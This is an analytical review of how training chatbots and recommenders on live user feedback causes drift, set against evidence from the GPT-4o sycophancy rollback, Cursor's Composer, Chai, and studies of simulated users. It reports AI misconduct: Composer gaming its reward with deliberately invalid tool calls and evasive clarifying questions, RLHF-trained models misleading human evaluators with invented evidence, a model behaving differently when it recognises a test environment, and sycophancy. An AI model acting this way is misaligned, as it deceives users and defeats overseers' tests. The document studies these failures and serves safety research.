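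A new model can disturb these habits. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording changed between their last GPT-3.5 sessions and their first GPT-4 sessions about as much as a newcomer's wording varies. Some of this difference would have appeared without a new model, because the comparison across the switch covers a longer period than the comparison before it. These users also chose to switch, so they knew the model was new. Users may not explore in the same way if a developer retrains a chatbot every week without announcing it.

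These findings fit with those from the music player. Cen and colleagues gave people a reason to steer and told some of them which signals counted, whereas WildChat users got neither. The chat study also covered only opening messages, so it can't show whether people changed how they rated answers. It does suggest that a simulation should include people with settled habits, because a simulated user who starts every conversation afresh always acts like a newcomer.

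### Simulated users with nothing at stake

In the video example, a simulated woman who doesn't consider the second day watches all eight comedy clips she likes, so the simulation predicts that she will get the popular feed, full of football, on the second day. The real woman skips four of the comedy clips and gets twenty woodworking clips instead. Most current simulators are designed in a way that causes this mistake. Williams and colleagues, for example, used new users in each round, so no user met the chatbot that their ratings had helped to train.

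The same gap appears in simulators built for recommender systems. *Mirroring Users* (2025) defines a simulated user by the probability of choosing each item, given the user's profile, history and the list on the screen. The definition does not include later recommendations. A simulator that learns from real users can still copy strategic clicks, since the woman's record includes the comedy clips she skipped. But if the app stopped counting comedy views, she would start watching comedy clips again, while her simulated copy would probably keep skipping them. The copy would then have level fidelity under the old system but no effect fidelity when the system changed.

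Newer simulators have some of the missing parts. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), simulated users keep a full history, reflect on it periodically and develop new interests. *AlignUSER* (2026) trains simulated users to predict what follows when they click on an item, turn to the next page or leave, and to compare those outcomes with what a real person chose. These users matched human behaviour more closely than earlier simulators did. But a simulated user that can predict what a click opens does not necessarily know how the click will change next week's feed, and neither design gives users the goal of changing their feed.

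No published study appears to have given simulated users the goal of steering a system and then compared their behaviour with real users'. Researchers could test this by repeating the music player experiment with simulated listeners, using the same messages, to see whether the promise of recommendations adds about 3.6 likes and dislikes. The message about likes would be a weaker test, since a language model trained to follow instructions might press like more often simply because the message mentions it.

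Simulated users would also need realistic beliefs about how feedback works, including wrong ones. When Haupt and colleagues asked people what they would watch to get more sport on TikTok, most associated clips about cutting beards and losing weight with sport, often because of ideas about what men watch. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about recommender systems and may steer more competently than the people it simulates. People may also expect feedback to work faster than it does. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, 2020) reports an experiment in which people taught simulated learners fairly well when the learners changed quickly and gave little weight to later rewards. A chatbot that is retrained every few weeks responds much more slowly than those learners.

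Strategic users could speed up drift towards flattery or slow it down. The man who quarrelled with his sister might enjoy hearing that he was right but withhold his thumbs-up because he doesn't want a chatbot that always agrees with him. Someone else might approve a mediocre but affectionate answer in the hope of a warmer chatbot. Researchers can write either goal into a persona, but they would have to guess how many users have it, because nobody has measured that among real chatbot users.

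## What happened when deployed assistants were trained on real users

OpenAI, Meta, Cursor and Chai Research have each described how they changed a live assistant in response to its users' reactions. These accounts are the closest thing we have to a record for checking forecasts of drift. Each company chose what to report about its own product, and none measured how the change affected users' lives. Experiments on people and a study of real conversations with Claude provide some of the missing evidence.

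### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff monitoring early usage could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

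The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. OpenAI doesn't report training a version without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from users' feedback.

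Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a live A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though their main worry was its tone and style. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions.

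The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. The covariance formula from the second section implies that training changes average feedback by roughly β times the variance of that feedback, which can't be negative. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will therefore tend to earn more of them, whether or not its new answers are good for users. OpenAI also used other rewards, so a good result wasn't guaranteed, but a test based on thumbs was unlikely to reveal a problem caused by training on thumbs. Simulated users who copied people's immediate reactions perfectly would have approved the update too. Testing with them could have revealed the problem only if someone had also scored the answers for sycophancy.

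In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on OpenAI's user forum). It then promised to block releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality even when A/B tests look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. Later in 2025, it described the tests on hard conversations from the fifth section. Tests like these score the answer itself, so a model can't pass them just because users like its answers.

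Meta's experiment with hearts also shows why people need to read the chatbot's answers. Han and colleagues tested each version of the chatbot on at least a million live prompts. Their reward model, in effect a very simple simulated user, had correctly predicted that the versions trained on hearts would earn more of them. The researchers noticed only by reading the messages themselves that the chatbot was ending conversations unnecessarily.

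### A coding model retrained every five hours

Cursor first trained on live users with Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

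0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favours suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. Live feedback can evidently improve a product when the user's reaction is close to what the developer wants.

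Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a coding agent that carries out longer tasks. In each round, the company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no serious decline, it releases the new version. A round takes about five hours. For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report these results from A/B tests:

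| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

These are small improvements in what users do, which is better evidence than a rise in thumbs-up ratings. But the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and the shorter delay may explain some of the drop in complaints. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) found that, on a different product, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

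Composer also learned two ways to hack the reward. One involved tool calls, which an agent makes to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never count against Composer. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail the task.

Some invented numbers show how strong this incentive can be. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a working call leads to success on only 20% of hard tasks. Working calls would earn −0.6 on average, while broken calls would effectively earn 0 because their examples are discarded. With β at 5, one round of training by the formula would raise the share of broken calls on hard tasks from 1% to about 17%. Cursor solved this by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, they would earn −1, and training would make them rarer.

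In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Unchecked, this would have made its editing rate fall sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab also earned zero for doing nothing, but Cursor wanted it to hold back when it was unsure.

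Both hacks came from how Cursor discarded and scored its data, not from users' poor judgment. Even a perfectly realistic simulated user would not have exposed them without Cursor's filtering and scoring code. With that code, a crude simulated user would probably have revealed the broken calls. The questions are harder to predict because they also depend on users' patience. A simulated programmer who cheerfully answers every question would make the evasion look more rewarding than it would be with an irritated real one.

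Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacks are less likely to succeed in live training because real users are less forgiving than a benchmark. That is plausible for code, which users can test by running it. But they don't report that users' complaints revealed either hack, and users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the version that the company had to withdraw.

Training on synthetic tasks can also lead to unexpected reward hacking, as Cursor found when it gave Composer 2.5 many more of them than Composer 2 (25 times as many). In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in the fake one. If chatbots can likewise recognise simulated users, a forecast based on those users could be wrong even when they react exactly as people would.

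Most academic work on learning from real conversations does not keep training a deployed model on its own users. Jin and colleagues, for example, trained on a fixed set of conversations. They expect major gains from continual training, but they did not test it.

### Training for engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters for entertainment. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on the behaviour of the app's users, such as whether they kept talking or pressed a button to get a different reply. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted reward. The chatbot never changed, so this was a single round of selection rather than a full feedback loop.

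The team then gave separate groups of new users chatbots with different reward models for thirty days. The table compares each group with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
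| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Rewarding replies that kept people talking made conversations much longer, but rewarding replies that people accepted increased retention by twice as much. A simulation of single conversations would have ranked the reward for keeping people talking higher. To predict which users will still be there after a month, a simulation would need to model their lives outside the conversation and their reasons for coming back.

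Explicit ratings were less useful. About 84% of rated replies had the maximum four stars, and a reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars did not clearly lengthen conversations. Models that predicted whether it would get at least two or three stars lengthened them by 9–10%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than seeking perfect ones. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the longer conversations were good for anyone, and these figures would look the same whether users stayed because they were happy or because they were hooked.

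### Approval from people who cannot check

A programmer can check Composer's code by running it, but many people have no quick way to check an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what training for approval does in that situation. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with up to three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with up to ten minutes for each.

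| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Judging errors before training | After | Change in acceptance of wrong work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, votes from a public chatbot comparison site | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | +23.5 points |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | +24.1 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | +18.3 points |

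Approval rose, but the models got hardly any more answers right. In the second row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The question-answering model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the tests evaluators tended to try, even when the code was wrong.

The programming experiment also tests simulated raters, because no person scored the programs during training. Evaluators in a pilot tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This simple rater's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63). The model trained on it then misled real people. A simulator has to make the same mistakes as people to predict this kind of drift, since a rater that checked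 every program thoroughly would have trained a more honest model, and a forecast based on it would have missed the problem.

Spending longer on each answer might have protected the evaluators. But most chatbot users don't spend three minutes looking for flaws in an argument, and they aren't paid a bonus for finding them.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method on their own models. It did no better than chance, although it had been almost perfect at finding flaws that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Safeguards that work on planted misbehaviour, including behaviour planted through a persona prompt, may therefore fail on misbehaviour that emerges from ordinary training.

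### What validation does to people

Sycophancy about a quarrel is harder to detect than an incorrect program because there is no correct answer to compare it with. The version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* published in *Science* in March 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people. One is the live chat described in the first section. In the other two, people imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised their actions.

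Endorsement made people 1.6 to 2.1 points more convinced they were right, on a scale from 1 to 7, and 1.0 to 1.3 points less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of people who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsement. Yet across the experiments, people rated the endorsing answers 9–15% higher in quality.

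People's ratings did not reflect how much an answer influenced them. Participants who read that the advice came from a person trusted the source more and rated the advice higher than those who read that it came from an AI, but the advice swayed both groups about equally. A simulator could therefore match every rating in the experiment without giving any indication of the harm.

The experiments compared approving answers with disapproving ones, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Training acts on the difference in ratings between answers that the same chatbot might plausibly give, which is probably smaller than the difference the experiments measured.

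Even so, the result challenges an assumption in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, where ordinary users rate validation poorly and only a gameable minority rewards it. In these experiments, the average person preferred validation, and none of the traits the researchers measured significantly changed that preference. If most users like being told they were right, training on their feedback can make a chatbot more sycophantic with everyone, without it learning to identify vulnerable users. This is closer to what happened to GPT-4o.

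### A month with a friendlier chatbot

A preference measured in one session may not last. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled its friendliness with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one kind of behaviour. The five settings ranged from a cold one, in which the chatbot was formal and distant, to a warm one, in which it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and tried to build a relationship. Another 1,506 people talked to a chatbot once and answered questions a month later.

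In the first session, people rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warmer chatbots and grown to like the colder ones. They did not find the warmer chatbots more helpful at any point.

With gaps of that size, training on first-session ratings would push a model towards warmth more than two and a half times as strongly as training on ratings from people who had used it for a month. Simulated users who meet the chatbot for the first time in every round, as in Williams and colleagues' study, always show the first-session gap.

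People also rated moderate warmth highest, so drift driven by their ratings should slow and then stop near that level, where more warmth no longer improves the rating. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already about halfway from neutral to that level. A simulation that uses a persona prompt describing the user only as wanting warmth would predict drift with no such limit.

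People stayed attached to the warm chatbots even as the chatbots' appeal faded. Users of warm chatbots were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than users of cold ones, and sadness rose over the month in every group. A month with a warm chatbot also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship, whereas a single session had no clear effect. The warm chatbots had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health.

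Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. So after the first few weeks, training on ratings could push a chatbot in the opposite direction from training on return visits. But the study measured intentions rather than voluntary use, and participants had agreed to come back every weekday.

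### How users rated disempowering conversations

In *PRISM-X*, people rated conversations higher when the chatbot was more sycophantic, but they were paid participants and the chatbots had little chance to do harm. *Who's in Charge?* examined ordinary users' conversations with Claude for the potential to distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Examples include agreeing that a user's relatives were conspiring against them and writing romantic messages for the user to send word for word. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common of the three harms at that level. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with under 1% of those about software, so Cursor's experience with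 programmers is a poor guide to a chatbot that gives personal advice.

To find out how people felt about such conversations, the researchers examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice or moral judgement and showed signs of regretting it.

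Feedback can therefore discourage a harm that people recognise before they rate, but not one that still feels like insight to them when they rate. The risky-advice simulation by Williams and colleagues didn't include this kind of regret, because its simulated users always enjoyed the risk.

These comparisons don't show that users gave a thumbs-up because of the harmful parts. Each rating covers a whole conversation, people who leave ratings aren't typical users, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Even so, the ratings should have been lower if users had noticed and disliked these patterns.

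Potentially disempowering conversations also became more common in the rated sample, rising sharply around June 2025. This resembles drift, but the researchers couldn't identify the cause. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the increase was too gradual for a new release to explain all of it. Users may also have grown more willing to confide, and a different mix of people may have been leaving ratings.

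In a separate test, the researchers used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, not just ones users approve of. It chose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowerment. The rate of disempowering answers among those chosen changed little when the model had more answers to choose from. Training on users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably have raised that rate. This fits OpenAI's belief that its main reward signal had limited sycophancy until the update weakened that signal.

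### Checking the simulations' predictions

The table sets the main predictions from simulated feedback loops against this evidence.

| Prediction | Evidence from real users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training on approval increases sycophancy | GPT-4o, although OpenAI changed several things at once; one round of training in *PRISM-X* | Supported |
| Chatbots learn to mislead people who can't check | Wen and colleagues' evaluators | Supported |
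| Standard tests miss the drift | OpenAI's offline tests looked good, but none tracked sycophancy | Partly supported |
| Only a minority rewards validation | The average participant preferred it in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | Contradicted for advice about conflicts |
| A steady preference drives a behaviour to its extreme | People preferred moderate warmth and tired of it | Contradicted for warmth |
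| Chatbots single out rare gameable users | No published test | Untested |
| Drift spreads to settings outside the training data | No published test | Untested |

A researcher can easily change the share of simulated users who reward validation. The preference for moderate warmth is harder to simulate, because someone must first measure what level of warmth people like most and how fast their liking fades.

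The GPT-4o case comes closest to a test of targeting. OpenAI has seen cases where a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. Targeting could produce such cases, but so could a model that was equally eager to please everyone and knew more about some users. OpenAI could test which explanation is right by sending the same messages to the withdrawn model and its predecessor, with memories that describe either a dependent or an independent user, and checking whether the withdrawn model treats the two kinds of user more differently than its predecessor did.

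None of the cases tests how fast drift happens. Cursor reports how long a round takes but not how many rounds led to its A/B results, and OpenAI reports neither. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, but the companies have published nothing that shows how many rounds it would take with real users.

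## Recommender systems: simulated loops beside field experiments

Researchers have simulated feedback loops in recommender systems for longer than in chatbots, and some shops and streaming services have run experiments that randomise what real users see. The loop is simpler than a chatbot's. The system shows a list, the user picks something, and the pick becomes training data.

These researchers fear a drift toward narrower consumption. This can mean a fall in *variety per person*, which is how varied one user's consumption is, or in *variety across people*, which is how much users differ from one another. If everyone in a town stops playing only their own favourite band and starts playing the same twenty bands, variety per person rises while variety across people falls.

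### A hundred users and one formula

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users without any language model. At each step ten new items appear, a recommender ranks the items for each user, and the user takes the one with the highest value of

rank^(−0.8) × how much the user expects to enjoy it

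The formula keeps the top item in the list at its full value and cuts the tenth to about 16% of its value. A user therefore chooses the tenth item only if she expects to enjoy it more than six times as much as the first. The formula approximates how click rates fall down a list. They fall partly because the best results tend to come first, so the formula may exaggerate how passively people follow a ranking, but the findings held with other versions of the formula.

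People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items. Chaney and colleagues therefore compared each recommender with an ideal one that knows every user's tastes exactly. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items both users chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose.

When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, then returned to the ideal level. When it was retrained at every step, this excess similarity kept growing, and users didn't enjoy their items any more as a result. The users who enjoyed their items least were generally those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. Showing everyone the most popular items made users most alike, and using the items' attributes to match them to each user's interests made users least alike.

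In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt this simulation from its published description and ran each version 400 times instead of ten. They got the same pattern, though not exactly the same numbers, so the result doesn't come from a quirk of the original code. But both teams used the same rule for how users choose, so their agreement can't show that people choose that way.

The rule that simulated users follow when choosing items affects the results. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which replacing one model of choice with another significantly changed the predicted diversity. Chaney's simulation also simplifies by giving every user the same rule, so users differ in their tastes but a high rank sways them all equally. A few real users who always scroll to the end of the list would give the recommender data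 about items it had ranked low, which might slow the narrowing.

### Language models go shopping

Language models offered a more humanlike replacement for the formula. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) names RecAgent, from 2023, as the earliest simulator based on language models, and describes the first attempts to reproduce narrowing with such simulators as limited in depth.

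One of those attempts was Agent4Rec, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *On Generative Agents in Recommendation*. They built 1,000 simulated users from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. For each one, GPT-3.5 summarised a real person's tastes from 25 films in their history. It then played that person, paging through recommendations, choosing films to watch and rating them, until the simulated user became tired or dissatisfied and left. When the team repeatedly retrained the recommender on these choices, its recommendations narrowed.

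Two design choices make this result hard to interpret. Each film's profile included its average rating and popularity, so a simulated user could choose films by public taste alone. The team also removed every film whose genre GPT-3.5 couldn't identify from the title. This makes the model less likely to invent details, but it probably removes mostly obscure films, which are the ones narrowing is supposed to hurt.

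The largest of the recent simulations is RecLoop, from *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* It uses the purchase histories of 4,905 Amazon customers who bought office products and 19,412 who bought toys. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The recommender reads a customer's history and lists five products.
2. A language model, Qwen3-8B, plays the customer and picks exactly one of the five, giving a reason. It sees the customer's recent choices and a profile that it updates every five cycles.
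3. The program adds the chosen product to the customer's history.
4. The researchers retrain the recommender on all the histories.
5. They measure how varied the recommended lists were, both for each customer and across customers.

The study ran 15 cycles with each of four recommenders. SASRec and Mamba4Rec give every product a score. TIGER and OneRec are *generative*, which means they write out a product's code piece by piece, usually from the general to the specific.

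The table shows the Jaccard index, which measures how much two customers' lists overlapped at the end, and the Gini coefficient for toys, which is 0 if the recommender shows all products equally often and close to 1 if nearly all its recommendations are for a few products.

| Recommender | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini coefficient, toys, first to last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
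| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

An overlap of 0.223 means that two customers' lists of five had nearly two products in common. For office products, all four recommenders ended with a Gini coefficient between 0.966 and 0.993. A shop with 2,420 products would score 0.966 if it showed only 82 of them, all equally often, and 0.993 if it showed only 17.

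The study concludes that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The office results support this, but the toy results are mixed. OneRec's toy customers ended up the most alike, and both generative systems concentrated on fewer toys than the older systems did, from the first cycle to the last. In most cases, the lists also covered a narrower mix of product categories at the end than at the start.

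Some narrowing was almost bound to happen, because a simulated customer has to buy one of the five listed products in every cycle. It can't leave, search for something else or act on a friend's tip, so once the lists narrow, the purchases must narrow too. The study ran each combination only once, did not calibrate its customers against real behaviour, and states that its figures should not be read as estimates of real narrowing. A useful check would be to run the same loop with customers who pick at random from the five. If the lists narrowed just as much, the language model's choices would contribute little to the forecast.

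### Loops in which nobody chooses

Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, go further and remove the user's choice altogether. Their program takes a log of what people really watched, bought or visited and replaces the later part with the recommender's suggestions, as if everyone had accepted all of them. They used this method to retrain recommenders based on language models over five periods, with data on films, books and local businesses.

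Two of the three systems favoured popular items more than people did in their actual choices, and this gap generally widened over the periods. The third, A-LLMRec, did not, possibly because it sometimes invented items, which made up 4% of its film recommendations and 13% of its local business recommendations. Recommendations can evidently drift toward popular items without any simulated user preferring them.

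A-LLMRec got up to 6% worse at finding the films people went on to watch when the log contained only recommendations, but 24% better when Park, Lee and Lee kept half of people's real choices in it. Changing the assumption about how often people follow recommendations therefore reversed the forecast. Part of the improvement must come from the fresh information about people's tastes in real choices, which a simulated user would have to supply equally well.

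Barlacchi and colleagues varied the same assumption in smaller steps. They simulated two years of shopping by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening by 366 users of the music site Last.fm, and retrained eight recommenders every month. Each choice came from the recommender's list with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0 to 1 between simulations. Otherwise the user picked from a mixture of generally popular items, personal favourites and unfamiliar items.

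By the end, users who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied histories, especially on Last.fm. But Amazon customers' purchases became more concentrated on popular products. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for all purchases was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everyone always did. On Last.fm, the coefficient hardly changed.

Variety per person went up when people who follow the recommender are compared with people who don't at the same point in time, which is the comparison needed to find the recommender's effect. Barlacchi and colleagues call this gain illusory because each person's variety fell over the two years, however often people followed recommendations. But it fell even when nobody followed them, and in that case the recommender can't have been the cause. Their measure probably explains much of the fall. It is a Gini coefficient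 over everything a person has ever bought, and it can rise, which counts as less variety, even if habits stay the same. Suppose a woman buys coffee every week, along with one thing she has never bought before. After four weeks she has bought coffee four times and four other things once each, so her coefficient is 0.30. After a year it is 0.48, although she still shops the same way.

### Film ratings as a test of realism

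Researchers usually test simulated users by checking whether they reproduce a real person's recorded choices and ratings. In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) gave each of 1,000 simulated users 20 items, half of which the real person had interacted with, and asked which ones those were. For films, Agent4Rec's users sorted 69% of items correctly and SimUSER's sorted 79%. The strongest version of the later *AlignUSER* reached 83%.

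These scores look less impressive when correct items are rare, as in a real catalogue. When only two of the 20 films were correct, the strongest version of AlignUSER sorted 72% of them correctly, while rejecting all 20 would have scored 90%.

The records are also a poor measure of taste, because a film missing from someone's history may be one she would love but has never come across. Chaney and colleagues point out that MovieLens recommends films to its users, so its data partly reflect what an earlier recommender showed them. A simulator that matched the data perfectly would reproduce that influence along with people's preferences.

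Language models may also have been trained on the data used to test them. In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT and Llama models for the contents of the same MovieLens collection. Every model they tested had memorised some of it, and how well the models recommended films was related to how much they had memorised.

The rating tests raise the same suspicion. They usually measure error as the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. On MovieLens, where people give one to five stars, SimUSER had an RMSE of 0.50 and the strongest version of AlignUSER had 0.43. People are less consistent than that when they rate the same films more than once. In *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009), the RMSE between a person's own ratings ranged from 0.56 to 0.82.

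A good simulator can beat that figure somewhat, because comparing two ratings counts a person's inconsistency twice. If each rating differs at random from the person's real opinion, the typical difference is between 0.56/√2 and 0.82/√2, or 0.39 to 0.58. A simulator that predicted everyone's real opinion exactly would still have an error in that range. The comparison is loose because the films and raters were different, but SimUSER and AlignUSER would have to predict people's real opinions almost perfectly to score as they did.

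The published scores have other oddities. Matrix factorization, a standard method of predicting ratings, had an RMSE of 1.21 in the same comparison. Predicting the overall average rating for every film would normally do better, with an RMSE of about 1.1 on MovieLens. Both papers also define ratings as whole numbers from 1 to 5. If the simulated and real ratings were both whole numbers, every error would be 0, 1, 2 or more, and the average squared error couldn't be smaller than the average error. But for the strongest AlignUSER version, the average squared error was 0.18 and the average error was 0.39. Some of the ratings must therefore have been fractions or averages, so the scores can't be compared directly with those of people choosing a number of stars.

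Simulated raters also tend to be too generous. Bougie and Watanabe correct for this by telling each one how picky to be. They label anyone whose real ratings average below 3.5 stars "extremely picky". This exaggerates how picky someone who gives most films three or four stars is, in order to offset the language model's positivity. The label may bring the average rating closer to the real one without making the simulated user dislike the same films as the real user.

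Consistency can also distort a simulated loop. RecLoop's customers always make the same choice when given the same prompt, while a real person might rate a film three stars on Monday and four on Friday. This noise averages out over many ratings, but when there are few, the recommender may stop showing a good film that happened to get a low rating first, and so never collect the ratings that would correct the mistake. A simulation without this noise would miss the resulting narrowing of recommendations.

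SimUSER also invents an age, occupation and personality for each user from the films they watched. *EchoTrace* suggests that such guesses can be unreliable. When a language model inferred the same kinds of details from MovieLens histories, it got 93% of occupations and 74% of ages wrong. Many of the wrong occupations were "film critic", which wasn't among the possible answers. It also got 25% of genders wrong, only slightly better than the error rate of about 28% from guessing "man" every time. SimUSER checks several candidate personas against the person's history and keeps the best, which may reduce such errors. Its personas did reduce the rating errors, but a persona can usefully summarise someone's taste in films even if it gets their personal details wrong.

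### Shopping sessions and past A/B tests

*AlignUSER* also compared simulated shoppers with recordings of real people shopping online. It learned from such recordings, whereas Agent4Rec and SimUSER rely on prompts.

| | People | Agent4Rec | SimUSER | AlignUSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages per session | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Difference from people's purchase rate, in points | – | 12.1 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
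| Next action predicted exactly | – | 23% | 24% | 51% |

Training on real sessions clearly made the simulated shoppers more realistic. However, these results all measure level fidelity in a shop that stayed the same, and a feedback loop changes the shop. Both papers also report scores for how human the simulated users seem, but these are only another language model's ratings, since they came from GPT-4o.

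A better test for forecasting drift measures effect fidelity using 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation service. Each test compared different ways of recommending food to real customers, mainly by how many pages they visited. The researchers ran simulated customers through the same alternatives. SimUSER's results tracked the real ones more closely than those of Agent4Rec or RecAgent, and AlignUSER's tracked them more closely still.

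Bougie and Watanabe then used SimUSER to choose the settings of a recommender. They report that customers viewed an average of 3.87 pages before leaving under these settings, compared with 3.21 under the old settings and 3.26 under settings chosen by a standard accuracy measure. This is among the best evidence that simulated users can predict what real users will do. But people may visit more pages because they enjoy browsing or because they can't find a meal they want. The A/B tests also compared systems at only one point in time, and *AlignUSER* warns that its approach may need extra components for longer-running uses such as news and social media feeds.

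### Podcasts, products and political videos

Field experiments avoid the question of realism because their users are real. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette et al., 2020) reports one on about 900,000 Spotify users in 17 countries. One group got podcast recommendations personalised using the music they listened to, and the other got recommendations for podcasts popular among people of similar age and sex.

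Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%. It lowered the variety of what each person listened to by 11.5% and raised variety across people by 6.0%, so people's listening became less alike. Listening also changed in parts of the app where the experiment had not altered the recommendations.

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) studied a large North American retailer with 82,290 products and more than 1.1 million users. Some users saw recommendations of the "customers who bought this also bought" kind, and others saw none. The recommendations made total sales less diverse, particularly when they relied on purchases instead of page views. Shoppers tended to discover the same products as one another, though individuals didn't necessarily buy a narrower range and some bought a wider one. Sales of niche products rose, but their market share fell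 because sales of popular products rose even more.

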